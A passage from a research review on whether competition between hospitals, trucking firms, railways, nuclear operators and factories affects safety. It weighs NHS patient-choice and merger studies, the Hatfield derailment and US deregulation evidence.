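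A hospital's quality could distort this measure of competition. An excellent hospital might attract patients from far away, which widens the circle and makes the hospital appear to have more rivals. Or it might win nearly all the local patients and look like a monopolist. Cooper and colleagues therefore used an *instrument*, something that affects competition but should have no other connection with deaths. Their instrument was the variation in distance from a GP practice to its four nearest hospitals, after allowing for the distance to the nearest one.

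For example, suppose two practices are each 5 km from their nearest hospital. The next three are 15, 20 and 30 km from the first practice, but all within 10 km of the second. Patients of the second practice have more realistic alternatives, so their hospitals face more competition. Hospital locations have changed little since 1948, so these distances are unlikely to reflect how good a hospital is today. With the distance-based instrument, the estimated effect more than doubled, but it was so imprecise that the increase could be due to chance.

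Competitive areas are often cities, which might have improved for other reasons. To test this, Cooper and colleagues reran their analysis with competition between secondary schools, which is also stronger in cities, in place of competition between hospitals, and found no effect on heart-attack deaths. The timing of the improvement is weaker evidence that hospital competition was responsible. When they estimated each year separately, about 70% of the gain in competitive areas came in 2007, and the changes in 2006 and 2008 could easily be due to chance.

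Gaynor and colleagues compared hospitals' death rates in 2003/4, before the reform, with those in 2007/8, after it. To keep quality from distorting their measure of competition, the HHI, they calculated it from where patients would be expected to go given factors such as distance, rather than where they actually went. Heart-attack patients were more likely to die at hospitals in less concentrated markets before the reform, but less likely to afterwards.

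Gaynor and colleagues counted deaths anywhere within 30 days, while Cooper and colleagues counted only deaths in hospital, which a hospital can reduce by sending patients home sooner. Gaynor and colleagues also found that deaths from all causes fell more where there was more competition, that patients went home sooner and that costs did not rise. In the version published in 2013, they again conclude that competition saved lives without raising costs. Bevan and Skellern cite Gaynor and colleagues' estimate that the reform saved about 4,800 years of life annually.

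The two studies examine the same reform in many of the same hospitals, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### Does the heart-attack result hold up?

*Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality* (Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues, 2018) repeated the test with data up to 2010/11 and more information about each patient. Death rates range from 3.2% to 9.8% depending on the type of heart attack, so a change in the mix of cases could look like a change in the quality of care. The new payment system may also have changed how hospitals recorded illnesses. Moscelli and colleagues therefore adjusted for the type of heart attack and let the effect of each patient characteristic change after 2006.

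With these adjustments, the benefit for heart-attack patients almost disappeared. The death rate, which averaged 7%, fell by 0.18 percentage points more at a hospital with the average number of rivals than at one with none. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from a fall of 0.91 points to a rise of 0.56.

The interval is wide enough to be consistent with the earlier result. Cooper and colleagues' estimate implies that the death rate fell faster in an area with average competition than in a monopoly area, by about 3% of the death rate a year. The gap would average about 7–8% over the five years after the reform, and Moscelli and colleagues' interval includes a reduction of 13%. But the heart-attack result clearly depends on how researchers adjust for differences between patients, and it is less certain than the titles of the original papers suggest.

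The same study found stronger evidence for hip fractures, which are also emergencies. The death rate, which averaged 3.5%, fell by 0.62 percentage points at hospitals with the average number of rivals. Even this estimate is imprecise, with an interval from almost zero to 1.22 points.

### The critics and the replies

Researchers argued publicly over the early results. *No evidence that patient choice in the NHS saves lives*, by Pollock and colleagues, appeared in the *Lancet* in 2011. *In defence of our research on competition in England's National Health Service* was a reply in the same issue from the researchers who did the English studies. A co-editor of a health policy journal, writing for the Health Foundation, a British charity, thought competition might have a marginal benefit at best.

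One objection is that a national programme to improve the treatment of heart disease, which the government began in 2000, reduced heart-attack deaths at the same time. Many people credit the programme with large reductions in mortality. If cities adopted the new treatments first, we would wrongly attribute the effect of those treatments to competition.

Bevan and Skellern raise this objection and describe two replies from Gaynor and colleagues. First, deaths from all other causes also fell more in competitive areas, which a heart programme would not explain. Second, when Gaynor and colleagues adjusted for use of the main heart treatments and ambulance response times, the estimated benefit of competition grew. Drugs that dissolve blood clots had done most to reduce heart-attack deaths, and their use had increased mainly in rural areas, where there was less competition. These are good replies,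 although neither addresses the changes in patient mix that Moscelli and colleagues examined later.

Researchers also dispute whether heart-attack mortality is a good measure of a hospital's overall quality. Cooper and colleagues defend it because English hospitals with more heart-attack deaths also tended to have more deaths overall, with a correlation of 0.33 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But Mordoh (2011), in *Critical Review of the Quality and Competition Measures*, cites an American study by Rosenthal that found similar correlations, 0.30 to 0.34, between death rates for different conditions. Rosenthal took this as a reason not to judge a hospital by a single diagnosis.

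Rosenthal's interpretation seems better, because a correlation of 0.33 means that heart-attack mortality accounts for only about 11% of the variation in overall mortality (0.33²). Overall mortality is even more weakly related to the results of planned surgery. Bevan and Skellern found no significant relationship between hospitals' overall death rates and how much patients said they had gained from hernia and hip operations.

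Competition may still have saved lives, but fewer heart-attack deaths are poor evidence of better planned surgery, which is what patients were choosing and hospitals were competing for. Bevan and Skellern add that managers who concentrated on planned surgery could easily have neglected emergencies. They think the studies' main finding is that this did not happen.

Critics also want to know what hospitals did differently. Bloom and colleagues studied hospital management in 2005–6, just before the reform. They compared areas with more and fewer hospitals, relying on the fact that governments avoid closing hospitals in marginal constituencies, which leaves those areas with more of them. Each additional rival hospital improved management by 0.4 standard deviations and reduced heart-attack mortality by 9.5%.

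However, better management would explain only part of that fall. In Bloom and colleagues' data, an improvement of one standard deviation in management went with a heart-attack death rate 0.66 percentage points lower, so an improvement of 0.4 standard deviations would go with a rate about 0.26 points lower. A fall of 9.5% in a death rate of around 14% is about 1.3 points, five times as much. Management is hard to measure, which could make its effect look too small. Hospitals in marginal constituencies may also have done better because they were safe from closure, as Bevan and Skellern suggest.

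### The American evidence

Medicare has paid American hospitals fixed prices since the 1980s, but researchers have no single reform like England's to study, so they mostly compare areas with different numbers of hospitals. This makes it harder to separate the effect of competition from the effects of other local differences.

In *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?* (2000), Kessler and McClellan studied Medicare heart-attack patients from 1985 to 1994. Cooper and colleagues report that the effect of competition was ambiguous in the 1980s, but that in the 1990s patients in more competitive areas were less likely to die. Kessler and Geppert later found that competition helped high-risk patients and made no difference to low-risk ones. Hospitals in competitive areas gave sicker patients more intensive treatment and healthier patients less.

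Gowrisankaran and Town (2003) used similar methods in the Los Angeles area and found the opposite. Where hospitals competed more for Medicare patients, more patients died of heart attacks and pneumonia. They suggest that Medicare paid less than it cost to treat these patients, so the hospitals had no reason to attract more of them.

Two results support this explanation. Gowrisankaran and Town found that competition for patients of health maintenance organisations reduced deaths from the same two conditions. These organisations are private insurers that negotiate their own prices with hospitals. Shen (2003) found that more heart-attack patients died when Medicare paid less, particularly in competitive areas.

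But according to Mordoh, Gaynor and Town think it unlikely, in a 2011 review, that Medicare paid less than the cost of treating heart attacks. Colla and colleagues also describe heart attacks as profitable to treat, though they studied a later period. If Medicare did cover the cost, the Los Angeles result has no good explanation. That result comes from one region, so it doesn't outweigh Kessler and McClellan's national study, but it is a reason not to assume that fixed prices always make competition safe.

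### Planned operations got worse

The most serious evidence against the English reform comes from planned operations, for which patients could choose their hospital. Moscelli and colleagues studied hip replacements, knee replacements and heart bypasses from 2002/3 to 2010/11. They measured quality by how many patients returned to hospital as an emergency within 28 days of going home. For bypasses, they also counted deaths.

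Because these patients chose their hospital, the researchers had to separate the effects of poor care from those of having sicker patients. They predicted each patient's choice, mainly from the distance to each hospital, and used the part they couldn't predict to adjust for illness that the records missed. The adjustment increased the estimated harm by about a fifth for hips and doubled it for knees.

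The table compares the results with the 2018 estimates for emergencies. The last column shows how much more the rate changed after 2006 at a hospital with the average number of rivals than at one with none.

| Patients | Outcome | Typical rate | Effect of the reform (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Death within 30 days | 7.0% | −0.18 (could be chance) |
| Stroke | Death within 30 days | 16.6% | −0.16 (could be chance) |
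| Hip fracture | Death within 30 days | 3.5% | −0.62 |
| Planned hip replacement | Emergency readmission | 5.7% | +0.57 |
| Planned knee replacement | Emergency readmission | Under 2% | +0.30 |
| Planned heart bypass | Emergency readmission or death | 1.1% (deaths) | No clear change |

Emergency readmissions therefore rose by about a tenth after hip replacements and almost a fifth after knee replacements. Hospitals with more rivals also made these patients wait longer than they otherwise would have and sent them home sooner, which may have caused some of the readmissions.

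Other studies of planned surgery do not show a clear benefit from competition either. Feng and colleagues found that hip surgery patients reported slightly greater improvement in their health where there was more competition, but the difference could be due to chance. Skellern found worse results for several operations under more competition, but when he compared each hospital only with itself over time, these differences could also be due to chance.

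### Why a hospital might want fewer patients

Moscelli and colleagues think hospitals let quality fall because they lost money on these patients. In 2009/10 and 2010/11, the average loss was £750 for each knee replacement, £485 for each hip replacement and £370 for each bypass. The NHS based its prices on hospitals' average costs in the two previous years, so prices fell behind whenever costs rose. If an operation cost an average of £5,000 in those years and £5,400 now, the average hospital would lose £400 on each one.

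A purely commercial hospital would stop taking patients at a loss, but a public hospital may provide better care and treat more people than is profitable, because its staff care about patients and its managers are under pressure to shorten waiting lists. Patient choice then makes good care more expensive to provide, because it attracts more patients whom the hospital treats at a loss. Suppose the hospital loses £500 on each extra patient. If a better recovery programme would have attracted 10 more patients a year before the reform, they would have added £5,000 to its annual cost. If 30 come after the reform because patients respond more strongly to quality, they add £15,000, and the hospital may decide not to go ahead.

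Waiting lists also weaken competition. A hospital with a queue already has all the patients it can treat, so a better reputation mostly makes the queue longer. In Moscelli and colleagues' model, a hospital that cares only about profit and has a waiting list provides the lowest quality it can, however many rivals it has. The simple theory of fixed-price competition leaves this out because it assumes a hospital can always treat one more patient at the same cost.

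The estimates of losses are rough because they are averages, while the theory depends on the cost of treating one more patient, and because they come from several years after the reform began. Hospitals also lost money on bypasses, where quality didn't change. This might be because the loss was smaller, or because there was less competition. Only 47 NHS sites did bypasses, compared with more than 230 for hips or knees, and almost no private clinics competed for bypass patients.

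Hospitals might also have moved effort to where it would be noticed. Moscelli and colleagues found that at hospitals with more rivals, deaths after hip fractures fell while readmissions after planned hip replacements rose. The same department, and often the same staff, treats both groups. If patients judge a hospital by its published death rates, managers have a reason to put their best people on emergencies. This could happen even if the price weren't below cost, and we can't tell from the data which explanation mattered more.

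The reform may still have helped patients overall, despite the harm to planned surgery. England performs more than 45,000 hip replacements and a similar number of knee replacements a year, so the estimates imply roughly 400 extra emergency readmissions a year. The fall in hip-fracture mortality implies about 60 fewer deaths a year among patients aged 35 to 74, not counting the disputed benefit for heart attacks. Patients could also move to better hospitals, which can reduce deaths even if no hospital improves. Gaynor, Propper and Seiler (2016) found that such moves reduced deaths among bypass patients.

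Together, the studies suggest that competition at fixed prices tends to improve care when hospitals earn more from an extra patient than the treatment costs, have room to treat that patient, and can expect patients or their GPs to notice the improvement. The first condition has the most evidence, from Los Angeles and England, but researchers did not directly measure the cost of an extra patient in either place. A government that wants competition to make hospitals safer therefore has to raise the prices it sets as costs rise, or hospitals will have a reason to discourage the patients whom good care would attract.

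## What happens when hospitals compete on price, or merge?

English hospitals had competed before, in the 1990s, when they could win business by charging less. The Conservative government created this "internal market" in 1991. It turned hospitals run by local health authorities into separate public bodies called trusts, which competed for yearly contracts to treat the authorities' patients. Family doctors could also volunteer to become "fundholders" and buy some kinds of hospital care from their own budgets.

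The buyers had good reasons to look for low prices. Health authorities had tight budgets, and fundholders could keep any savings to invest in their practices. Patients paid nothing, so they cared about quality rather than price. But they had little choice of family doctor, and therefore little influence over who bought their care.

Trusts officially had to charge their average cost. Propper, Burgess and Green (2000), in *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?*, think hospitals probably broke this rule in individual departments, where the government could not easily check, but roughly kept to it overall. A hospital that wanted to lower its prices overall therefore had to lower its costs.

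Buyers knew much less about safety than about prices and waiting times, because the government did not publish hospitals' death rates until 1999. Theory predicts harm when competition makes buyers more sensitive to price but hardly more sensitive to safety, and this market was close to that case.

### More rivals, more heart-attack deaths

Once the death rates were public, Propper, Burgess and Green used them to compare about 200 hospitals. They counted deaths in hospital within 30 days among heart-attack patients aged 50 and over who arrived as emergencies between 1995/6 and 1997/8. They measured competition by the number of trusts within 30 minutes' drive of each hospital, relative to the population.

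Hospitals with more rivals had higher death rates. The average death rate was 19%. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, local unemployment and the type of hospital, the rate was 0.9 percentage points higher at a hospital at the 75th percentile of competition than at one at the 25th. A second measure of competition, the share of local people who could reach more than 20 trusts, gave a very similar result.

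Nobody buying care could have noticed a difference this small. The average hospital treated about 320 of these patients a year, so a death rate 0.9 percentage points higher means about three more deaths. Chance alone would typically move the yearly total by about seven in either direction (√(320 × 0.19 × 0.81) ≈ 7). Only 29% of the hospitals in the lowest tenth for death rates in 1995/6 were still there a year later. Propper and colleagues suggest that waiting so long after creating the market to publish the death rates may have been a mistake. That seems fair, but buyers would have needed several years of figures to learn much about any one hospital.

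The study's main weakness is that it compares different places at one time. Inner cities have more hospitals and also poorer, sicker people, and adjusting for unemployment may not remove the whole difference. Propper, Burgess and Green also examined all heart-attack deaths, including those outside hospital, in nearly 8,000 small areas. In most areas, having more hospitals within reach was associated with more deaths, but in the most competitive fifth it was associated with fewer. Heart-attack patients were also more likely to die in competitive areas in 2003/4, several years after the government had stopped promoting competition. Either the damage lasted a long time or something else about those areas was partly responsible.

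### Shorter waits, more deaths

A later study deals with much of this problem by following hospitals through the 1990s. The government introduced competition in 1991, promoted it until 1995, and then played it down. After 1997, a new Labour government discouraged it. If the extra deaths occurred because cities have sicker people, the gap in deaths between competitive and uncompetitive areas should not have followed these changes in policy.

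*Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) again found higher heart-attack mortality where hospitals faced more competition. A summary of their 2003 working paper adds that the gap was widest around 1995, when competition peaked. Over the whole period, the extra deaths associated with competition outnumbered the lives saved by better medical technology. Hospital Healthcare (2008) puts the gain from technology at 7%.

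Waiting times, however, fell where there was more competition. Buyers could see waiting times but not death rates, and Propper, Burgess and Gossage conclude that hospitals put their effort into what was easy to measure and neglected what was not. If competition had only left hospitals short of money, we would expect waiting times to have got worse too.

This is the clearest evidence in any of these industries that competing organisations shift effort from hidden safety to visible service. Most other studies measure only one of the two. Dao, who measured spending on both at airlines, found the opposite, perhaps because strict maintenance rules left airlines less to cut.

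The evidence is still indirect, because the researchers saw the results of hospitals' decisions but not the decisions themselves. Managers may have moved money from emergency care to shortening the waiting list, or emergency care may have suffered because staff were busy elsewhere. The researchers also concede that overall quality could have risen. Heart-attack patients don't choose their hospital, so hospitals might have neglected them while improving planned operations, which buyers were more likely to take elsewhere. No one measured the results of those operations well enough to tell.

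Drawing on the two English experiments, Propper warned that a "free-for-all in prices" would bring back the problems of the 1990s (Medical Xpress, 2010). She also warned the government against its habit of merging hospitals, because fewer competitors could mean less improvement in care.

### What happened when rivals merged

If competition makes hospitals less safe, removing competitors might make them safer. England tried this after 1997, when Labour set out to replace competition with cooperation. By 2006, 112 of 223 general hospitals had merged, and the typical local market had gone from seven hospitals to five.

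Many of the hospitals that merged were already in financial trouble, so comparing them with all other hospitals would make the mergers look responsible for earlier problems. Gaynor, Laudicella and Propper therefore matched merged hospitals with similar ones that stayed independent in *Can Governments Do It Better?* (2011). They argue that the choice of which hospitals merged was often political, since areas where the governing party had won or lost by less than five percentage points had about 10% more hospitals per person than safe seats.

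The researchers followed the hospitals from two years before each merger to four years after it. Merged hospitals treated fewer patients and employed fewer staff, but their productivity didn't change and their finances got worse. Patients waited longer, and there was no sign of better clinical care. The researchers would therefore require anyone proposing a merger to provide robust evidence that it will help.

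American mergers have had similar results, although private organisations decided on most of them. In a study published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Beaulieu and colleagues compared 246 hospitals acquired by other hospitals or hospital systems in 2009–13 with hospitals unaffected by mergers. According to Harvard Medical School, where several of the researchers work, deaths and readmissions did not improve after the mergers, nor did measures of good practice, such as giving pneumonia patients antibiotics promptly. Patients' ratings of their experience got somewhat worse.

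Weaker competition might explain the lower ratings, but the ratings fell mainly at hospitals whose new owner already had poor ones. This suggests that bad management may have spread from the buyer to the hospital it bought, which could happen even if the two had never competed. The result is also an average, so some of the mergers may have helped patients.

*Systematic Review of Integration Strategies Across the US Healthcare System* (Satiani et al., 2025) screened 1,297 articles from 1990 to 2024 and kept 37. Quality fell or stayed the same in 20 of the 26 that examined it, and prices rose in 13 of the 14 that examined them. The quality count combines harm with no effect, so it cannot show that mergers usually damage care. It is better evidence that mergers rarely deliver the improvements their supporters promise. The review also includes mergers between hospitals and doctors' practices,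 which do not necessarily remove a competing hospital.

### Why bigger hospitals haven't been safer

Mergers might improve safety for two reasons. According to the theory of reputation, a firm with a larger profit margin has more to lose if customers catch it cutting quality, and American hospital mergers do raise prices. A merged hospital also treats more patients, and surgeons tend to get better with practice.

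The economists Mark Pauly and Lawton Robert Burns explained in a 2025 article why these benefits have not appeared. They told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that practice improves results only if each doctor or site treats more patients. Merged hospitals often keep the same doctors and sites, so nobody gets more practice. They also found no evidence that merged hospitals provide more nursing care per patient, or that doctors make better decisions because they have more colleagues to consult.

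The larger margin may not help either, because a merger also leaves patients with fewer places to go. Suppose a hospital earns $1,000 on each patient, and 40% of its patients would leave if they learned that its care was poor. It stands to lose an average of $400 per current patient. Now suppose it merges with its main rival and raises its prices, so that it earns $1,500 per patient, but only 10% would leave because the next hospital is an hour away. It then stands to lose only $150 per patient, so it has less financial reason to protect its reputation even though its margin is larger.

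Pauly and Burns go further and argue that a hospital with more power over prices will not find it profitable to improve quality. That seems too strong as theory. If a merger made insurers less sensitive to price but left patients just as ready to leave over poor care, the hospital would earn more from each patient and have more reason to attract patients with better quality. The studies of actual mergers are more convincing than this argument.

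They recommend that regulators refuse mergers between local competitors. If a regulator has to approve one, they suggest making approval conditional on better quality and undoing the merger if quality doesn't improve. But they concede that nobody has found a robust set of quality measures, which would make such a condition hard to enforce.

### Would a merger cause more injuries?

Some researchers believe that mergers do serious harm. *Does hospital competition reduce rates of patient harm in the English NHS?* (Whitehouse and Schiraldi, 2019) covers about 1.2 million hospital patients in 2013–15, when the government again fixed most prices. It counts patients who fell or developed a pressure ulcer, a blood clot or a urinary infection in hospital. About 2.8% had at least one of these harms. The harms depend heavily on nursing and ward management, which earlier studies of death rates had mostly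 ignored.

Whitehouse, an economist at the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), and Schiraldi, of the London School of Economics, compared departments within the same trust. A trust's eye department might have three competitors nearby while its heart department has one. The two departments share a board and finances, so these cannot explain why one harms more patients than the other.

To keep a department's quality from distorting the measure of competition, Whitehouse and Schiraldi used an instrument, as Cooper and colleagues did. Theirs was based on how many NHS hospitals each patient could reach, and on how likely the patient was to choose each one judging mainly by distance. They estimate that

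change in the chance of harm = 0.05 × change in (1 / number of competing trusts).

If a merger leaves two competing trusts instead of three, the chance of harm rises by 0.05 × (1/2 − 1/3), or 0.8 percentage points. If it leaves one instead of two, the chance rises by 2.5 points, which would nearly double the average rate. Whitehouse and Schiraldi report larger relative increases, 41% for a merger at the typical department and 182% for one that creates a monopoly, probably because they calculate the increase separately for each patient and many patients start with a very low risk. They also found that deaths in hospital were more common where there were fewer competitors.

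HSJ's *Hospital mergers increase death and harm, CMA study suggests* reported that mergers could raise death rates by up to 550%. The Health Foundation's *'Hospital mergers increase death and harm'?* (2019) replied that the CMA study could not substantiate the claim that competition benefits patients. It said many similar studies use the same approach and called for more rigorous research. The CMA treats the study as its authors' view, not its own.

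The paper's own figures give several reasons for caution:

- Without the instrument, the estimate falls from 0.05 to 0.003, and a merger that created a monopoly would add only 0.15 percentage points to the chance of harm. Almost the entire result therefore depends on the instrument being valid.
- The main analysis treats each quarter at a trust as separate evidence, although the number of competitors hardly changes from one quarter to the next. When Whitehouse and Schiraldi group all the quarters at each trust together, the 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.11.
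- With a different statistical model, which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1, the typical increase is 20% instead of 41%.

The mergers in the paper are also hypothetical. Whitehouse and Schiraldi predict their effects by comparing departments that have more competitors with departments that have fewer. Researchers who followed hospitals through real mergers found nothing close to a doubling of deaths or injuries, although they did not count the same harms. Results from real mergers are probably the better guide to a merger's effects.

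However, those results also count against the idea that hospitals were unsafe simply because they had rivals. Mergers in England removed rivals on a huge scale without any visible gain in clinical quality. The gap in heart-attack deaths had already passed its peak when the wave of mergers began, so ending the pressure to compete on price while quality was hidden may have helped instead.

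## What happened when trucking, railways and nuclear power were opened to competition?

The effect of competition on safety may also depend on how soon a fault costs a firm money. A trucking company can keep earning money from a truck with worn brakes until it crashes, while the owner of a nuclear reactor that develops a fault often has to shut it down and earns nothing from it until it restarts. Between 1980 and the early 2000s, governments opened trucking, railways and nuclear power to more competition, and researchers compared safety records before and after.

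### American trucking

Before 1980, the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal agency, decided which companies could carry freight between American states, what they could carry and which routes they could take. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 loosened these controls, while safety regulation stayed in place. Econlib's *Trucking Deregulation* explains that the act made licences much easier to get and let companies raise or lower their rates by 15% without challenge. Traynor reports in *The effect of the 1980 Motor Carrier Reform Act on highway safety* that the number of trucking companies rose and prices fell.

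Accidents involving heavy trucks rose in the early 1980s, and critics feared that companies were cutting safety spending to stay competitive. But accidents can also rise because trucks drive more miles. Alexander's *Motor carrier deregulation and highway safety* examined the critics' concern.

Traynor and McCarthy (1991), in *Trucking Deregulation and Highway Safety*, argue that earlier researchers looked only at whether lower prices reduced spending on safety. Deregulation also changed the routes trucks could take and the total distance they drove. If the old rules forced a truck to drive 800 miles between two cities 600 miles apart, its risk per mile could rise by a third on the direct route before the trip became more dangerous. Lower prices, however, increase total mileage by encouraging businesses to send more freight by road.

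Allowing for all three effects, Traynor and McCarthy found that deregulation did not make the roads less safe and may have made them safer. This doesn't rule out cuts to maintenance, because shorter routes could have offset the added risk.

The OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010) describes Rune Elvik's review of 25 studies of transport deregulation, 11 of them about roads. Elvik concluded that deregulation did not appear to have harmed safety. However, governments often strengthened safety regulation at the same time. In the United States, new laws tightened truck standards and inspection budgets grew, so the accident record reflects both competition and stricter supervision.

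There is less evidence on whether trucking companies in financial trouble are more dangerous. Corsi (2012) assumed that deregulation had no direct link to truck safety, but listed the safety records of unprofitable and new companies among the continuing issues.

Low freight rates could also affect safety through drivers' pay. Several researchers have found that companies that pay their drivers more have fewer crashes. Many long-distance drivers earn a fixed amount per mile, so a pay cut gives them a reason to drive for longer. A driver who needs $1,000 a week has to cover 2,500 miles at 40 cents a mile, but 3,333 miles at 30 cents. But better pay also attracts more experienced drivers, and if every company raised pay, the companies couldn't all hire the most experienced ones. Raising pay across the industry might therefore prevent fewer crashes than a comparison between companies suggests.

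Businesses that hire trucks would struggle to identify the dangerous companies. Northwestern University describes a study of 20,000 trucking firms in which the 2.5% that did badly in both of the government's safety programmes had an average crash rate twice that of the rest. The most dangerous firms are generally small, so even they rarely crash. If a safe firm averages one crash every ten years and a dangerous one averages one every five, about 90% of the safe firms and 82% of the dangerous ones will have no crash in a given year, so a customer can learn very little from a clean record.

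### Railways in America and Britain

Congress also deregulated American railways in 1980, but that reform made companies richer. According to Savage, whose study the OECD report summarises, railways in the 1960s were so short of money that they let their track deteriorate while introducing heavier freight cars. Derailments caused by broken rails rose sharply.

After the reforms of 1970–80, deaths fell among railway staff, trespassers and people using level crossings. Savage credits the railways' better finances, stronger safety enforcement and federal money for level crossings. Clarke and Loeb, who studied 1976–92, also suspect that higher profits helped. If a shortage of money makes firms less safe, as Rose's airline study suggests, deregulation can improve safety where the old rules kept firms poor.

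Britain's railway reform was closer to what critics of competition fear. From April 1994, the government split British Rail, the public company that ran the tracks and the trains, into about 100 organisations and privatised them. A new company, Railtrack, took over the tracks and signals and hired engineering firms to maintain them. Companies competed mainly for contracts and franchises rather than for individual passengers. People worried that responsibilities would become unclear and that information about hazards would get lost between companies.

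In *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (2007), Andrew Evans of Imperial College London tested whether privatisation had made the railways less safe. He measured how fast accidents per train-kilometre had fallen under British Rail since 1967, then calculated how many accidents would have happened after privatisation if that trend had continued.

| Type of accident | Yearly fall in the rate under British Rail | Expected after privatisation | Actual |
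|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as falls from trains | 3.6% | 319 | 209 |
| Fatal train collisions and derailments | 5.0% | 10.8 | 9 |
| Fatal collisions with road vehicles | 1.5% | 43.5 | 28 |
| Significant train accidents, mostly non-fatal | 4.3% | 1,146 | 915 |

The figures cover nine or ten years up to 2003, and the last row includes metros and starts in 1971. Every type of accident was rarer than expected. The differences in the first and last rows are too large to be due to chance, but those in the other two rows could be.

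Train collisions and derailments killed 59 people, compared with about 40 expected. The 1999 collision at Ladbroke Grove, London, killed 31 of them. Such disasters are so rare that the whole excess could be due to chance. Evans also notes that British Rail would have used the same types of train.

Evans does not credit privatisation with the improvement. An obvious alternative explanation is the growth of the Railway Inspectorate, the government's safety regulator, from 31 staff in 1988 to 71 just before privatisation and 186 by March 2002. The United States, by contrast, had fewer inspectors per airline after deregulation.

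Later evidence suggests the improvement lasted. A later paper listed by Imperial College London puts the long-term fall in the rate of fatal train collisions and derailments at 7.2% a year, faster than the 5.0% a year under British Rail. Evans also studied Japan, which privatised its national railway in 1987, and found slightly fewer train accidents than the earlier trend predicted, though the difference could be due to chance.

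### The Hatfield derailment

The strongest evidence against British rail privatisation comes from the Hatfield crash, which killed far fewer people than Ladbroke Grove. On 17 October 2000, an express train travelling at about 115 mph derailed near Hatfield, north of London, killing four people and injuring 70. The North Mymms History Project (2023), a local history site, quotes the official finding that the rail had "multiple and preexisting fatigue cracks".

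Inspections had already found that the rail was in poor condition, according to the Health and Safety Commission's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* (2002). Someone should have replaced it or slowed the trains.

Railtrack owned the track but left its maintenance to contractors, which was part of the problem. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield rail crash* says that investigators traced underlying causes to the maintenance contractor, Balfour Beatty. The investigation board wanted Railtrack to install systems that would give it basic information about its track, such as the number of defects, and to keep that information when it changed contractors. The board also told Railtrack to check its contracts for any "perverse incentive" to neglect the track, and to find a way to send contractors new safety standards without lengthy contract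 changes.

MPs reached a similar view two months after the crash. Public Finance's *MPs give Railtrack a rough ride* (2000) reports that they called Railtrack's supervision of safety procedures "totally inadequate". They also found it hard to understand why the company needed such extensive emergency repairs if its earlier maintenance had been good enough.

The need to keep trains running may also have delayed the repair. According to an opinion piece from the Evatt Foundation, workers were due to replace the rail a month after the crash, and would probably have done so much sooner if Railtrack and the engineers had agreed on a time during the busy summer. Railtrack's chief executive, Gerald Corbett, told MPs that "there is a conflict between performance and safety". The investigation board asked regulators to remove any conflict between service targets and safety.

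The journalist Christian Wolmar argues that the Hatfield and Ladbroke Grove crashes would not have happened under British Rail. Evans finds this plausible but impossible to prove, and points out that British Rail might have had other accidents instead. We can't investigate accidents that privatisation may have prevented the way we can investigate those it may have caused.

Both could be right, since the Hatfield inquiries give good evidence that splitting up the railway created new dangers, while Evans's figures suggest that these did not outweigh other improvements at the time. Broken rails were also common before privatisation. *Remembering Hatfield*, by the rail industry's safety body RSSB, says that they have fallen from a 40-year average of 750 a year to about 150, and the earlier average must include many years under British Rail.

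### Nuclear plants and the cost of a shutdown

For its first four decades, the American nuclear industry consisted of utilities, most of which owned only one or two reactors. Regulators set the utilities' prices to cover their costs. In the late 1990s many states began to deregulate electricity, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies (Davis and Wolfram, 2011, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*). These companies sold power in wholesale markets at fluctuating prices, and some policymakers feared that they would neglect safety to increase profits.

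Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this with a difference-in-differences comparison of the reactors that utilities sold and those they kept, adjusting for plant size and technology.

She used four main measures of safety:

- "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in a reactor's power, such as emergency shutdowns, that point to a malfunction
- fires
- serious enforcement actions by the safety regulator
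- workers' exposure to radiation

All four fell at the reactors that changed hands, relative to the others. Hausman concedes that the estimates are imprecise because unsafe events are rare, but says the results hold up under several methods.

Davis and Wolfram found that the sales also increased generation by 10 percentage points, so the reactors ran for more hours in which something could go wrong. If a reactor goes from running 80% of the time to 90% and has the same number of emergency shutdowns, it has 11% fewer per hour of operation.

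Hausman attributes the improvement to the cost of a shutdown. A nuclear plant is cheap to run, so its owner makes a large profit on each unit of electricity when fossil-fuel plants set the market price. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $25 above its running costs for each megawatt-hour. A two-week shutdown would then cost its owner $600,000 a day, or $8.4 million in total. A maintenance programme that costs $500,000 a year and prevents one such shutdown every ten years would save an average of $840,000 a year, so even an owner who didn't care about safety would pay for it. A utility whose regulated prices cover its costs may lose less from a shutdown.

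The evidence that safety improved is weaker than these results suggest. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) re-examined the data on initiating events and corrected what they considered problems with the data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant without the years 2008 and 2009. There is still no sign that the sales made reactors less safe, but it is uncertain whether they improved safety.

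Any improvement might also have come from the new owners' experience rather than from competition. Davis and Wolfram describe how the industry consolidated substantially after deregulation. A company that runs many reactors can apply what it learns at one to the rest, even if a regulator still sets its prices.

Hausman's data include no catastrophic release of radiation, the most important risk, so she has to assume that plants with fewer small problems are also less likely to have a disaster. She thinks strict safety regulation is essential because owners have only limited liability for a catastrophe. She also warns that her result may not apply to a plant about to close, because its owner has little future profit to protect and might skip repairs.

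### Injuries in American factories

Economists have also studied whether competition makes workplaces more dangerous. These studies test whether firms under pressure cut spending on safety, but they concern workers rather than customers, and a factory with a high injury rate can still make safe products.

McManus and Schaur (2016), in *The effects of import competition on worker health*, treated the growth of Chinese imports between 1996 and 2007 as a sudden increase in competition. Injury rates rose in the American industries that competed with those imports, particularly at smaller factories. In the working-paper version, they suggest that firms at risk of closing move resources from safety to productivity. Safety equipment such as a machine guard prevents injuries over many years, so a firm that may soon close has little reason to buy it.

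In a later study, Mao and colleagues similarly propose that imports reduce firms' sales and profits, leaving them less to spend on safety equipment and training (described in Fox School of Business, 2025).

However, *Import Competition and Workplace Safety in the U.S. Manufacturing Sector* (Lai, Lu and Ng, 2022) found that industries facing more import competition had lower injury rates and a smaller share of dangerous jobs.

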